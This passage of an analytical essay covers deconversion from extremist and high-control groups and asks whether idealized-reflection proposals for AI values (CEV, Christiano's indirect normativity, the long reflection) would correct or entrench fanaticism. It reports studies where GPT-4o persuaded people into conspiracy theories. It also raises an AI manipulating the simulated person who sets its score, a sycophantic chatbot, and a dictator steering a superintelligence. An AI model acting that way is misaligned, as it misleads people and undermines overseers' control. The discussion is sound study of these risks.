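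Other students took the leavers' places, so the pro-violence group made up 12.1 percent of the sample in the first survey and 12.9 percent in the second. Some of the movement is probably noise, because people who score unusually high once tend to score lower the next time. The researchers could also match only about half of the students in the second survey to their earlier answers. But if these results are even roughly right, a programme that enrolled pro-violence teenagers and tested them a year later would look successful even if it did nothing.

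### Leaving a high-control group

Most adults who join high-control groups also leave without anyone's help. Barker found this among new members of the Unification Church in London. The Canadian psychiatrist Saul Levine, who studied hundreds of young people in radical groups, estimated in 1984 that more than nine in ten returned home within two years. Leaving is harder for people who grew up in a group, because they have no earlier life to go back to, but many of them leave too. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, only about a third of Americans raised as Jehovah's Witnesses still identified as Witnesses, although Witnesses are expected to shun baptized members who leave.

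Heinz Streib, a German psychologist of religion, and his colleagues interviewed about 100 people in Germany and the United States who had left religious groups. They also gave questionnaires to more than a thousand people who had stayed. In 2009 they described five elements that deconversion can have: losing a kind of religious experience, doubting the doctrine, objecting to it morally, suffering emotionally, and leaving the community. A person can go through the others before doubting the doctrine.

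Leavers in both countries scored higher than members on openness to experience. Open people may be more likely to leave, or leaving may make people more open, and a single questionnaire cannot distinguish the two explanations. The German leavers also reported less purpose in life and worse relationships than those who had stayed. Leaving did not guarantee happiness, even for people who were glad they had left.

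Leavers went in many directions. Some gave up religion, others joined a different group, and others kept a private faith without belonging to anything.

### Deprogramming

In the 1970s and 1980s, some American parents paid for deprogramming rather than wait for their children to leave their groups. Supporters thought holding a member captive was the only way to get information to someone whose group controlled what he heard. Critics considered it kidnapping and pointed out that the captors were doing what they accused the groups of doing.

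The case of Jason Scott shows why a captive's change of mind is hard to interpret. Scott was an eighteen-year-old member of a Pentecostal church in Washington State when his mother hired the deprogrammer Rick Ross in 1991. Ross's team seized Scott and held him in a beach house for several days. Scott pretended to be convinced, then escaped when his captors took him out to a restaurant. If he hadn't escaped, Ross could have counted him as a success. In 1995 a jury awarded Scott nearly $5 million in damages.

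Deprogramming persuaded some people, some of whom were grateful. But two studies support Barker's observation that deprogrammed people were more hostile to their old groups than people who had left on their own. In 1984 the sociologist Stuart Wright reported on 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial religious groups. Two-thirds felt wiser for the experience, and only 9 percent felt that the group had duped or brainwashed them. Trudy Solomon's 1981 survey of about 100 former Unification Church members found that those with more contact with deprogrammers and anti-cult organizations were more likely to say that the church had brainwashed them.

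People whose families had them deprogrammed may have been more deeply involved to begin with, and so may have had worse experiences. But some of them probably learned from their new companions how to describe their past, as the Buddhist converts in Snow and Phillips's study had.

### Derek Black

Sometimes friends and arguments together change a person's mind. Derek Black grew up at the centre of American white nationalism. Black's father, Don, was a former Ku Klux Klan leader who had founded the website Stormfront, and the two hosted a radio show. In 2010 Black enrolled at New College of Florida without mentioning any of this. The following spring, a student found out and told the whole college, and many people shunned Black.

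The journalist Eli Saslow describes what happened next in *Rising Out of Hatred* (2018). Matthew Stevenson, an Orthodox Jewish student, invited Black to his weekly Sabbath dinners and deliberately avoided the subject of race. Another guest, Allison Gornik, began to ask Black about it in private. Over many months, they went through Black's claims about race, crime and intelligence one at a time, and Gornik supplied studies that contradicted them. Black gave up some of the claims while still defending the movement, then gave up more. In 2013 Black publicly renounced white nationalism in a letter to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups.

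Black has said that the anger on campus mattered as well as the dinners, because the anger made the harm done by white nationalism harder to ignore. This is also a single case, famous because the approach worked, and nobody has counted the similar efforts that failed. The 2026 study *Pathways Out of Violent Extremism* gives some support to the idea that such contact helps. It lists humanizing experiences with members of other groups among the reasons people give for leaving extremist organizations.

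Black may simply have adopted the views of new friends, as Lofland and Stark's converts did, especially since Gornik later became Black's partner. But the case differs from recruitment in two ways. Many of the claims they argued about were factual, and Black could check them. Black could also still hear the other side, since nothing in Saslow's account suggests that Gornik or Stevenson asked Black to stop reading Stormfront or talking to family.

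### Arguing with a chatbot

It is hard to separate the effect of argument from that of friendship in a case like Black's. An experiment with a chatbot comes closer to doing so, because the participants had no relationship with it. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. For some participants, GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model from OpenAI, then answered each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. The others talked with it about something unrelated.

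The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. About a quarter of the believers no longer thought the theory was more likely true than false. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the chatbot's claims and found that 99 percent were true. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened.

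This is good evidence that many believers in conspiracy theories respond to facts, at least when someone addresses their actual reasons. But most participants still leaned towards the theory afterwards. They were also volunteers in an online study who didn't risk losing friends or income by changing their answers, so they were in a much easier position than Clara or Daniel.

Later work looked at why the conversations worked. In a 2025 study, Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that the effect was about the same when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In another, Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the chatbot's instructions and found that it lost its effect when they stopped it from using facts and evidence, and that a warm manner was not enough on its own.

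Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it. A version without safety restrictions raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more favourably than the one that argued against it.

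The chatbot was therefore as persuasive for conspiracy theories as against them. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting them. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims also reversed the beliefs the first conversation had produced.

### What do leavers prove?

A convert says she was blind and now sees, and a few years later she may say the same about leaving. Both times she is judging the change by the views it gave her, so her approval is not evidence of which change was an improvement. Hindsight will also affect her account of each. Many people who leave also have someone to please, such as a parole board, a publisher or a family that has just taken them back.

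Testimony from even one sincere former member is still enough to show that a committed believer can change. Former members can also reveal what a group does in private, and investigators can often check this against documents or other witnesses. Their accounts are weaker evidence of why they left, and their confidence is even weaker evidence that they are right this time.

Most adult converts grew up outside the group, so they have seen both sides, just as leavers have. Having seen both sides is therefore no reason to trust leavers more than converts. To tell a good change of mind from a bad one, we need differences that an outsider could observe without taking anyone's word for them.

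One test is whether the persuasion still works when the persuader has to tell the truth. In the 2026 chatbot experiments, which tested this directly, the case for conspiracy theories depended much more on falsehoods than the case against them. The test is imperfect, because Chandra and colleagues' simulations showed that a chatbot can mislead people with selected true facts. It would therefore also help to ask whether the person gained or lost sources of information. Daniel dropped his old friends as he became more certain, while Black gained friends and could still listen to the old ones. Someone who leaves a group, joins an anti-cult organization and refuses to speak to any current member looks more like Daniel in this respect.

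Current and former members also differ in how much they would lose by changing their minds. A former member who decided that the group had been right after all could usually go back, perhaps after an awkward apology. A current member in Clara's position has far more to lose, so her continued belief is weaker evidence than the former member's continued disbelief. This too varies, since a well-known former extremist who earns a living from lectures would also have a lot to lose.

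The leavers Streib studied ended up with different views, whereas recruits to a movement arrive with different opinions and come to share one doctrine. If a single new authority were supplying the leavers' answers, we would expect them to agree more. Their disagreement does not make any of them right, and several of their new views contradict one another.

An outsider can use these differences to judge how much weight to give the fact that someone changed her mind, but still has to check the claims themselves, because none of the differences settles whether a belief is true. A deprogrammer who locks a young man in a beach house may talk him out of a false doctrine, and a woman who reads widely and keeps all her friends may still leave one mistaken religion for another.

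## Would idealized reflection correct a fanatic or confirm one?

People who leave extremist movements usually rethink their views with limited information, often while a group, a family or the police press them towards one answer. An idealization procedure is supposed to remove both the pressure and the limits on information. If fanatics have their facts wrong, such a procedure should correct them.

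### The argument from full information

The optimistic argument has four steps:

1. A fanatic wants to harm people because of something he believes about them, or about what the harm will achieve.
2. That belief is false.
3. With full information, he would give it up.
4. Having given it up, he would no longer want to harm them.

The same pattern holds in harmless cases. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a robot with no feelings, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness.

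Oskar, an invented farmer, believes that a minority in his country caused a famine by secretly burning grain, and he wants to drive them out. In fact, a plant disease ruined the harvest. If he hates the minority only because he believes they burned the grain, full information will remove his hatred, just as it removes Alfred's concern for the robot.

But Oskar may have believed the story because he already hated the minority, in which case he will look for another accusation when he stops believing this one. Or the story may have started the hatred, which has since become a habit that no longer depends on a reason. Learning this about himself would help if he disapproved of hatred, as Yudkowsky's Fred did, but not if he was proud of it.

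Ilse, who lives in the same village, also wants the minority gone, but she cares about national purity for its own sake. She knows about the plant disease but repeats the grain story because it is useful. The argument fails for her at the first step, because her wish to harm people does not depend on a false belief. She might still learn something awkward, such as that her own grandparents belonged to the minority.

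### Hare's fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare considered what someone like Ilse could say about that discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought that anyone who sincerely says something ought to happen is prescribing it for that case and every similar one. Suppose Adam owes money to Ben, who owes money to Carol, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If Ben says that he ought to imprison Adam, he must accept that Carol ought to imprison him. He probably won't accept this, so he has to withdraw the judgement. Hare thought the argument worked even if Ben had no debts, because Ben would still have to agree to go to prison if he were in Adam's position.

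In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare admitted that a fanatic can escape this argument. A committed Nazi can say that all Jews should die, and that he should die too if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare's chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* is about such people, who override others' interests in pursuit of an ideal. Ilse could give the same answer about her grandparents without contradicting herself or getting any fact wrong.

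Hare thought such people were very rare. According to *Ideas Endangering Peace*, a 1966 newspaper report of his views, he believed that no argument could compel a real fanatic, but that there were too few of them to worry about. He called Nazis, racists and Stalinists fanatics "of a sort", who were common and could take over whole nations through propaganda. He thought they would be no danger in a nation of intelligent, well-informed people who could think clearly. His view is close to the argument from full information, but he adds a guess about how often that argument fails. The guess is hard to check because people who say they would accept their own death seldom expect to have to do so.

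Hare later tried to refute the real fanatic too. In work from 1972 and 1981, he argued that to judge what should happen if I were the victim, I must give the victim's preferences as much weight as my own. On this view, an ideal is just another preference, and its weight depends on how many people hold it and how strongly. A Nazi who puts his ideal above his victims' stronger wish to live is therefore a kind of egoist.

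This reply depends on the numbers. Suppose 1,000 members of a minority each want to live with a strength of 100, and 1,000 Nazis each want them dead with a strength of 5. The totals are 100,000 and 5,000, so the Nazis should give way. But if 50 million people share the Nazis' wish, their total is 250 million, and the same reasoning would justify the killing. Hare could avoid this by ignoring preferences about how other people live, and he sometimes counted only people's interests. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such restrictions are awkward for a theory that is supposed to follow from the meaning of moral words. Hare also accepted that people can escape the argument by making no moral judgements. Ilse, for example, could say that she wants the minority gone and does not care whether it ought to happen.

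The designers of an idealization procedure could require everyone to weigh other people's preferences equally. That might well change Ilse's conclusion, but the impartiality would come from the designers and not from anything she had learned.

### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

Hare's fanatic sacrifices his own interests to an ideal. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who has no ideal and simply wants to torture people for fun. He knows all the relevant facts, has a good imagination and holds no values that conflict with one another. The blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), which discusses an article by the philosopher Sharon Street, describes how three schools of thought respond to him. They also imply different things about what reflection would do:

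| View | Could this Caligula exist? | Would he be wrong to torture? | What could reflection do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian: some moral values are part of being an agent at all | No | No such agent could exist | Show any cruel person a mistake |
| Humean: no value is common to all possible agents | Yes | Not by his own standards | Confirm his values |
| Realist: moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes | Yes | Yes | Correct him or leave him wrong |

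Realism fits the common intuition that Caligula is making a mistake, but it does not guarantee that he would discover the mistake. Carlsmith distinguishes realists who think ideal reflection always reaches the moral truth from those who think it may not. If the second group is right, a fanatic could reflect perfectly and still be wrong. Street also challenges realists by arguing that evolution shaped our moral judgements, and that it is unclear why that process would have led us to moral truths that exist independently of us. If it didn't, thinking longer with the same faculties may not help.

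Street takes the Humean side. She holds that a person's judgement about what they have reason to do is correct if it survives scrutiny in light of their other values, so Caligula would have a reason to torture. She adds that his reasons need not be ours, and that we could condemn and stop him. She also thinks hardly any real person meets the conditions in the example.

*Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) develops this last point. People often make mistakes by their own standards because they lack facts, overlook conflicts between their values or fail to imagine alternatives. The historical Caligula probably made many such mistakes. Someone who made none and still loved torture would be so unlike us that our intuitions about him may be worthless. Hopster cites experiments in which the more foreign someone was, the less willing people were to apply their moral judgements to him.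 The most extreme case was extraterrestrials.

This is more reassuring about Caligula than about Ilse. Few people value torture for its own sake, but loyalty to a nation or a faith is a common motive. Ilse's values are probably not fully coherent either, since she may be fond of a neighbour who belongs to the minority. On reflection, she could notice that this affection conflicts with her ideal of purity, but the conflict alone does not determine which she should give up. She could become more consistent by ceasing to care about the neighbour.

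A harder case for Street's view is a former Ku Klux Klan member who now despises racism and says he used to be mistaken. On her view, he was mistaken only if his values at the time, combined with better information and clearer thinking, would have counted against racism. Hopster replies that if those values would not have counted against it, the man is confused to blame his former self for missing something he could not have seen. But the man may mean that his old self reasoned well from vile values. He would then be judging his past by the values he has now, as people who join such groups also do.

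### Insight or mind-hacking?

Ilse's deepest value is purity by stipulation, but nobody could look up a real person's deepest value. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot that holds its goals. The programmers could give the robot more knowledge without changing its goals. People have no such slot, and their beliefs, desires and habits are tangled together. An idealization procedure is supposed to work out what a person's values are, so its designers cannot test it by checking whether it preserved them.

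Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. The novel might show him a better way to live, or it might be a form of brainwashing. After reading it, he would believe it had shown him a better way to live, but that does not settle the question now. Daniel's case raises the same question, since the footage that upset him was real.

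One possible test is whether a speaker could have persuaded his listeners of anything. If so, they have less reason to trust their conclusion. The early Moon converts, who might as easily have joined another unusual religion, do badly on this test. The test makes good sense for factual claims, because persuasion that would work for any claim is poor evidence that a particular one is true.

Carlsmith thinks the test is useful but too narrow. People grow attached to whatever family and home town they have, which fails the test, but we do not usually think of this as mind-hacking. The novel passes the test, because it would not make people egoists if it had a different message, but it might still be brainwashing. The Zizians' argument for never surrendering would probably pass too. The usual reason for the test also no longer applies if values cannot be true or false independently of us, because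 then no method of forming values can be unreliable in the way a method of forming factual beliefs can.

The order of experiences may matter as well. Suppose a young man reads a massacre survivor's memoir and a manifesto which teaches that the enemy exploits pity. The manifesto may disgust him if he reads the memoir first, but if he starts with the manifesto, he may take the memoir for an enemy trick. He has read both either way, so full information does not determine which person he becomes.

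The order of factual evidence would not affect a perfect reasoner's conclusion. If one report triples the odds of a claim and another halves them, the odds end up 1.5 times as high in either order, provided each report changes the odds by the same factor whichever comes first. No comparable rule makes order irrelevant for experiences that change what someone cares about.

Carlsmith considers the hope that different procedures would lead to similar results, or would at least all reject the worst ones. He thinks none of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on torturing cats. That is some comfort to a person who starts with fairly ordinary values. But Ilse's possible selves start from her values, and they might agree that the minority should go.

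### Why self-ratification is too cheap

Designers could let the person whose values they want to know choose the procedure. But a fanatic might choose one that locks in his beliefs before he learns anything new. If designers ask instead which procedure he would choose after idealization, they need a procedure for idealizing him first, so they still have to choose one themselves.

They might then look for a procedure that the resulting person would endorse. Carlsmith objects that "self-ratification is too cheap". If a process gives someone new values, she has a reason to approve of it, because it led her to promote what she now values. This reasoning works for almost any values. Carlsmith points out that someone able to brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light".

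Approval in advance is harder to get. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests taking small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next step. He expects this to help with obvious and urgent problems, such as the risk of a catastrophe, but thinks it will soon run into hard questions about which changes are best. Clara, the bookkeeper, is a warning against relying on this kind of approval, because she also agreed to each step as she came to it.

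A stricter rule would let the person see the final result before starting, and refuse it. Clara would surely have refused on her first evening if she had seen herself helping to lock a man up. But the same rule would let Ilse refuse to become someone who had stopped hating the minority, so it would protect fanatics from having their views corrected as well as protecting ordinary people from being corrupted.

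Carlsmith thinks that people are free to reject their idealized selves. A friend worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that this would be just one more fact about the friend, who could decide how to respond to it. But a fanatic could also reject his idealized self if it turned out to be kind.

### Wishing to be more zealous

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that idealizing a fanatic's preferences is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for advanced AI, relies partly on what we would want if we were the people we wish we were. According to the essay, many fanatics may wish to be more devout and zealous rather than wiser or more compassionate, and those who believe that God has revealed the whole truth may regard any change of belief as heresy.

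In the essay's thought experiment, the leader of a theocratic state gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing thousands of executions. If he learned that his beliefs were false, he would have to accept that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities. The question is whether an AI acting in his best interests would spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs instead.

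The leader's distress is a weak argument against idealization, because an AI might be able to work out, without telling him the truth, what he would want if he knew it. He may also want to be more devout because he believes that God exists and gave certain commands. If that belief is false, he is in Alfred's position, and full information might remove the wish.

According to the essay, fanatics often seem to want vindication more than truth. It cites Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true. But Amir may have wanted to fulfil the predictions because he sincerely believed that God had made them, so his case does not show whether his desire for vindication was deeper than his desire for truth.

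Designers could insist on full information even for people who don't want it. Carlsmith asks whether this is justified for someone who would choose to deceive himself and stop asking questions. Insisting overrides the attitudes of the person whose values the designers are trying to find, but if they don't insist, a fanatic can keep his false beliefs. Insisting is easier to defend when other people's lives are at stake, but the need to protect them isn't evidence about what the fanatic values.

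Some cruel wishes may not depend on religious belief. The essay reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries and analyses the 1,084 who met its inclusion criteria. In Britain, the United States and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, and also said elsewhere in the survey that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers. The essay classes Britain and China as mostly atheist or agnostic, so learning that there is no God might not change all of these answers. But people who choose "forever" in an online survey have probably not imagined what it would mean. Many might change their minds if they did, as Carlsmith's Denny would give up a new piano if he vividly imagined the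 lives his money could save.

The strongest evidence against the essay's pessimism is that some real fanatics have changed their minds with far less help than an idealization procedure would provide. The essay accepts that many can reform. But former extremists often credit new friends or bad experiences in the group as well as facts, so a procedure that supplied only facts might not change a fanatic's mind. If someone like Ilse is possible, then idealization need not deradicalize a fanatic. Her case does not show that idealization would usually fail, however, and nobody knows how many fanatics are more like Oskar.

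### Is an outcome we hate a mistake?

Suppose the procedure is over and Ilse still wants the minority gone. According to what Carlsmith calls "idealizing subjectivism", something is valuable relative to a person because her idealized self would favour it. On this view, Ilse is not making a mistake, and our horror at her conclusion reflects our own values and does not show that the procedure went wrong. Carlsmith accepts that the view allows for coherent people who want to maximize suffering.

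A subjectivist can say this and still fight Ilse, just as Street would stop Caligula. The conclusion is more troubling for a plan to give idealized values power over other people. Such a plan appeals mainly because idealization is supposed to remove mistakes, but Ilse has none left, and her neighbours have as much reason to fear her as before.

CEV has some protection against this, because the AI would act only where people's improved wishes agree, and the minority would hardly agree to its own expulsion. That protection is absent if a dictator builds an AI to serve only his own idealized wishes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that a collective decision-making system could include many views but restrict the outcomes it permits. Someone would have to choose those restrictions using their current, unidealized values. The essay warns that if fanatics make such choices,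 they may base them on a holy book or on *Mein Kampf*.

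## Which features of idealization procedures resemble radicalizing conditions?

An idealization procedure could leave cruel values like Ilse's in place, but it could also turn someone with ordinary values into a fanatic. That risk depends partly on the conditions in which the person reflects. If everyone around him thinks as he does and nobody else can reach him, he may change as Daniel did during his second year in the discussion group.

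### Three proposals

"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines this idea precisely. The definition picks out a model of a person that fits data about their brain. The simulated person uses unlimited computing power to work out what should happen, then specifies a score for the AI to maximize. The AI could reason about the result without running the simulation. For example, it could infer that the person would give torture a low score, much as a friend could.

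Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

Christiano announced the idea on LessWrong in a post called *Formalizing value extrapolation*. One reader objected that someone locked in a box for life with a moral question might grow resentful, become mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person would probably first build a very pleasant environment and a community to work with, which could consist of copies of the person, simulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critical response from the same year, objects that this leaves the hard part of the problem to a group of simulated people. It also means that nobody can say in advance who will be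 in the person's community.

Other proposals rely on copies from the start. In one that Carlsmith describes, many copies of a person argue with one another and with other people, and also bet, trade and vote. He also imagines a stricter version in which ten copies think for a thousand years and take a step of reasoning only if another ten would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. Carlsmith objects that there is no natural place to stop, since a hundred copies or a billion years would seem safer still.

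The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then undertake a "long reflection" in which the whole of society debates what a good future would be. *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea called viatopia. A viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Its conditions might include keeping many options open, helping people reflect on their values, and organizing debate so that better arguments win over time.

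Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that advanced AI will let each person run billions of private reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought. A long reflection could therefore contain many sealed rooms like Christiano's.

### Nine points of comparison

The table rates how closely each proposal matches nine conditions found in extremist and high-control groups.

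| Condition | One sealed person | Copies of one person | Long reflection | Strength of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from ordinary life | Yes | If no one else takes part | No | Strong for the sealed person |
| Like-minded company | If the person creates it | Yes | Partly | Strong for copies |
| One trusted source of information | Yes | Often | If people rely on one AI adviser | Moderate |
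| Pressure for consistency | Possible | Possible | Possible | Moderate |
| An ideal self to live up to | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weak |
| World-historical stakes | Yes | If a powerful AI uses the result | Yes | Moderate |
| Sunk effort | Yes | Yes, except for new copies | Yes | Weak |
| No exit | Yes | Usually | For society as a whole | Mixed |
| No outside test of the results | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong |

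Christiano's readers raised the problem of isolation, Carlsmith discusses consistency and the lack of an independent standard, and Forethought warns about pressure to conform. The other comparisons and all the strength ratings are inferences from research on extremist groups.

### Who else is in the room?

Suppose the simulated person is Daniel in his second year. He has unlimited computing power and wants company. He has already dropped his old friends, so he would probably recreate the discussion group.

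There is fairly good evidence that isolation matters in conversion to high-control groups. In Galanter's study, the workshop guests who joined the Unification Church had weaker ties outside it than guests who found the creed equally convincing but did not join. But many of the Buddhist converts Snow and Phillips studied kept their outside friends, so isolation is not necessary for conversion. The person sealed off to reflect resembles Galanter's recruits more than the Buddhists, because nobody outside can reach him.

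Participants in the LessWrong discussion worried that an AI trying to get a high score might find ways to influence the person who defines the score. One of them argued that the simulation should therefore be sealed, taking no input and producing its result blindly. This would stop the AI from manipulating Daniel, but it would also cut him off from the old friend who might have told him he was wrong.

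Copies of a person are a weak check on his reasoning because they share his blind spots. Suppose that each copy overlooks a bad step in an argument 20 percent of the time. If ten copies made their mistakes independently, all ten would overlook the same bad step about once in 10 million times (0.2¹⁰). But if 5 percent of bad steps fall in a blind spot that the original person had, all ten copies will overlook at least that 5 percent, and so would a million copies. Their agreement would still impress them, as the agreement of a dozen intelligent people impressed Daniel.

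Movements grow more extreme partly because doubters leave. Copies have an advantage here, because a copy who comes to doubt the majority's view cannot leave. His objections would stay in the discussion unless someone switched him off. In Christiano's proposal, the first person controls the whole environment and could delete anyone who disagreed. Deleting dissenters would be a literal case of Lifton's eighth feature of thought reform, in which the group decides who deserves to exist.

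The long reflection involves a far more varied group, including people who disagree from the start, but they can still press one another to conform. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, which regarded polygamy as a defining religious practice until the US government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president reported a revelation against new plural marriages, and today most Mormons disapprove of polygamy, so a belief that began as a concession can become sincere. Conformity does not always make views worse, and many people would regard this change as progress. But the pressure would have worked much the same way if the government had demanded something terrible.

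Relying on one source is risky even for someone surrounded by other people. Forethought expects that people may use different superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities. A person who consults only his own adviser could be misled, as the simulated user of the sycophantic chatbot was.

### What the task does to the person

Most people hold conflicting values, and idealization procedures often require them to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith questions why a person should give up other values for the sake of consistency, when consistency could be just one more thing they care about. He also asks why wanting to be rid of a desire should automatically count for more than the desire itself.

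If the Zizians did what prosecutors allege, a principle about never surrendering may have led them to override their reluctance to kill, though their desperate circumstances could also explain the violence. Consistency can also protect people, because someone who finds that an argument leads to murder can restore consistency by rejecting one of its premises, even if he can't yet say which one is false. The danger comes from a procedure that always resolves conflicts between general principles and judgments about particular cases in favor of the principle.

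The ideal self is a weaker point of resemblance. CEV refers to the people we wish we were, and Lifton found that thought reform demanded a purity nobody could reach. But in thought reform, other people watched the member and decided whether he had failed, while a solitary thinker has no such judge. He might have a different problem, because a simulated person who can edit his own mind could become as pure as he wishes. If Daniel wanted to feel no pity for accomplices, he could remove it in an afternoon. No real fanatic has been able to do this, so there is no evidence about what would follow.

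Both radicalizing groups and idealization procedures can involve high stakes. Brent Dill's followers gave him their time and money because they thought his recovery would change the world. The simulated person has better grounds for thinking that everything depends on him, since a powerful AI might act on his answer. But believing that the stakes are high doesn't always lead to extremism. Forethought calls the transition to superintelligence the most consequential period in human history, yet unlike fanatics, it concludes that people should avoid committing themselves to any narrow picture of an ideal society. Mike Blume believed that the future of the universe depended on him, and all he did in response was learn to program.

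Christiano pointed out that a person who finds himself in the sealed environment with an infinitely powerful computer will realize that his situation is hypothetical, and may then change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If Daniel decides that they don't matter, he could treat the people he creates as he likes, and get used to doing so. If he decides that only hypothetical people matter, he might neglect everyone the AI was supposed to help.

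Sunk effort is less worrying than it looks. After a thousand years of work, a person might hate to admit that he took a wrong turn in the first decade. But attempts to repeat Staw's experiment on failing investments have had mixed results, and designers who can copy the person have a remedy that no extremist movement has. They can start a new copy of him as he was on the first day, show it the thousand-year argument, and ask what it thinks. Because the copy has put no work into the argument, this removes sunk effort as a cause of error, but the copy will still share the original's blind spots.

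Having no exit could make the simulated person's reasoning better or worse. Clara had reason not to examine her beliefs because she would have lost so much by leaving. The simulated person lacks that reason, since he can't leave whatever he concludes. But he may still care when he finishes. One of Christiano's readers noted that if the simulation ended as soon as the simulated person found the answer, he might think mostly about his approaching death. He would then have a motive to delay, or to declare the question unanswerable.

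### How would anyone know it had gone wrong?

Brennan thinks inward-looking groups go wrong partly because they have no outside goal to reveal their mistakes. A person reflecting on their values may have the same problem. For an idealizing subjectivist, there is no separate answer to check the result against, while a realist believes there is one but has no way to measure it.

The lack of outside tests is the closest resemblance between the proposals and the troubled groups, and all three proposals share it to some degree. There is little evidence about how it affects people, though, and Black Lotus went wrong even though its building projects provided some outside tests. Such tests also fail if people explain the results away, as Hiram Edson did when Christ did not return in 1844.

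The long reflection has an advantage here, because people could try out their conclusions on a small scale and hear from those affected. Forethought credits past progress against discrimination largely to groups that protested, went on strike and spoke for themselves. But it adds that chickens cannot organize, people who don't exist yet cannot complain, and engineers might design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never object. A society could therefore reach a terrible conclusion about any of these groups without hearing any protest.

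### What the proposals leave out

Christiano's simulation would lack several conditions that matter in real radicalization. Nobody in it starts out with the job of recruiting Daniel, and nobody gains money or followers from what he decides. The long reflection is less protected from such influences, because governments, churches and companies would all have an interest in the outcome.

A person alone with a computer also has no one to fight, and nobody is treating his group unfairly. But Daniel would still remember his enemies, and could simulate them behaving as badly as he expects.

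Removing poverty and fear might do less to prevent extreme beliefs than to prevent violence. In the survey by Wintemute and colleagues, losing a job made no clear difference to support for violence, whereas the Zizians' theory of threats mattered only once someone threatened them. A comfortable simulated person has little reason to attack anybody, but this isn't reassuring in Christiano's proposal, because the AI carries out his conclusions.

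Far more information should help a good deal. Accurate facts from a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and Daniel could now find the six reports that his group left out. But even with unlimited access, he would have to decide what to look up first and when to stop, and he might never ask for them.

The greatest difference is that designers could run the process many times from different starting points. Daniel can't find out what he would believe if he had sat next to someone else in class, if his father had lived, or if he had heard the other side's case first, but simulations could show him. A researcher could also simulate the same person going through one church's workshops a thousand times, whereas Barker had to follow a thousand people to learn how many would resist them.

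Forethought doubts that these runs would all agree. People today seem morally close partly because they have done so little reflecting, just as two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres cannot end up far apart. If they walk a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will separate them. Reflection might also change direction along the way. If every step went in a random direction, two people who started together would typically be about √(2*n*) steps apart after *n* steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. Good arguments move people in the same direction, so real reflection should separate them less than this, though how much less is unknown.

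### Is it better to think outside society?

Carlsmith often consults an imaginary "ghost" version of himself. The ghost can go anywhere in space and time and watch how different choices would turn out, and other people's lives are as vivid to it as his own. It is alone, but unlike Christiano's sealed person, it can see everything. In an exchange with the researcher Wei Dai, Carlsmith described such selves as "outside of society", so they do little to impress others or coordinate with a group. He expects the ghost to lose interest in how Joe Carlsmith in particular is doing, because it sees him as one person among billions.

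Dai's view of morality makes this harder to accept. Dai describes morality as partly a tool for cooperation, partly a weapon against rivals and partly a status game. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that most people are playing status games and do not care about working out what is right through careful philosophy. In one of Dai's examples, respect for parents in China became a competition in devotion, until the model people held up was someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make broth for a sick parent. Each new extreme would have felt like moral progress to those involved.

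If morality depends this much on other people, someone who leaves society may lose some values because nobody is there to share them, and develop others that suit a solitary life, rather than discover what he valued all along. Dai also asked why the ghost would stop caring about status. Carlsmith granted that it starts out wanting status as much as he does, and that it could seek the admiration of imaginary equals. The lone attackers Ellenberg describes may have a similar imaginary audience.

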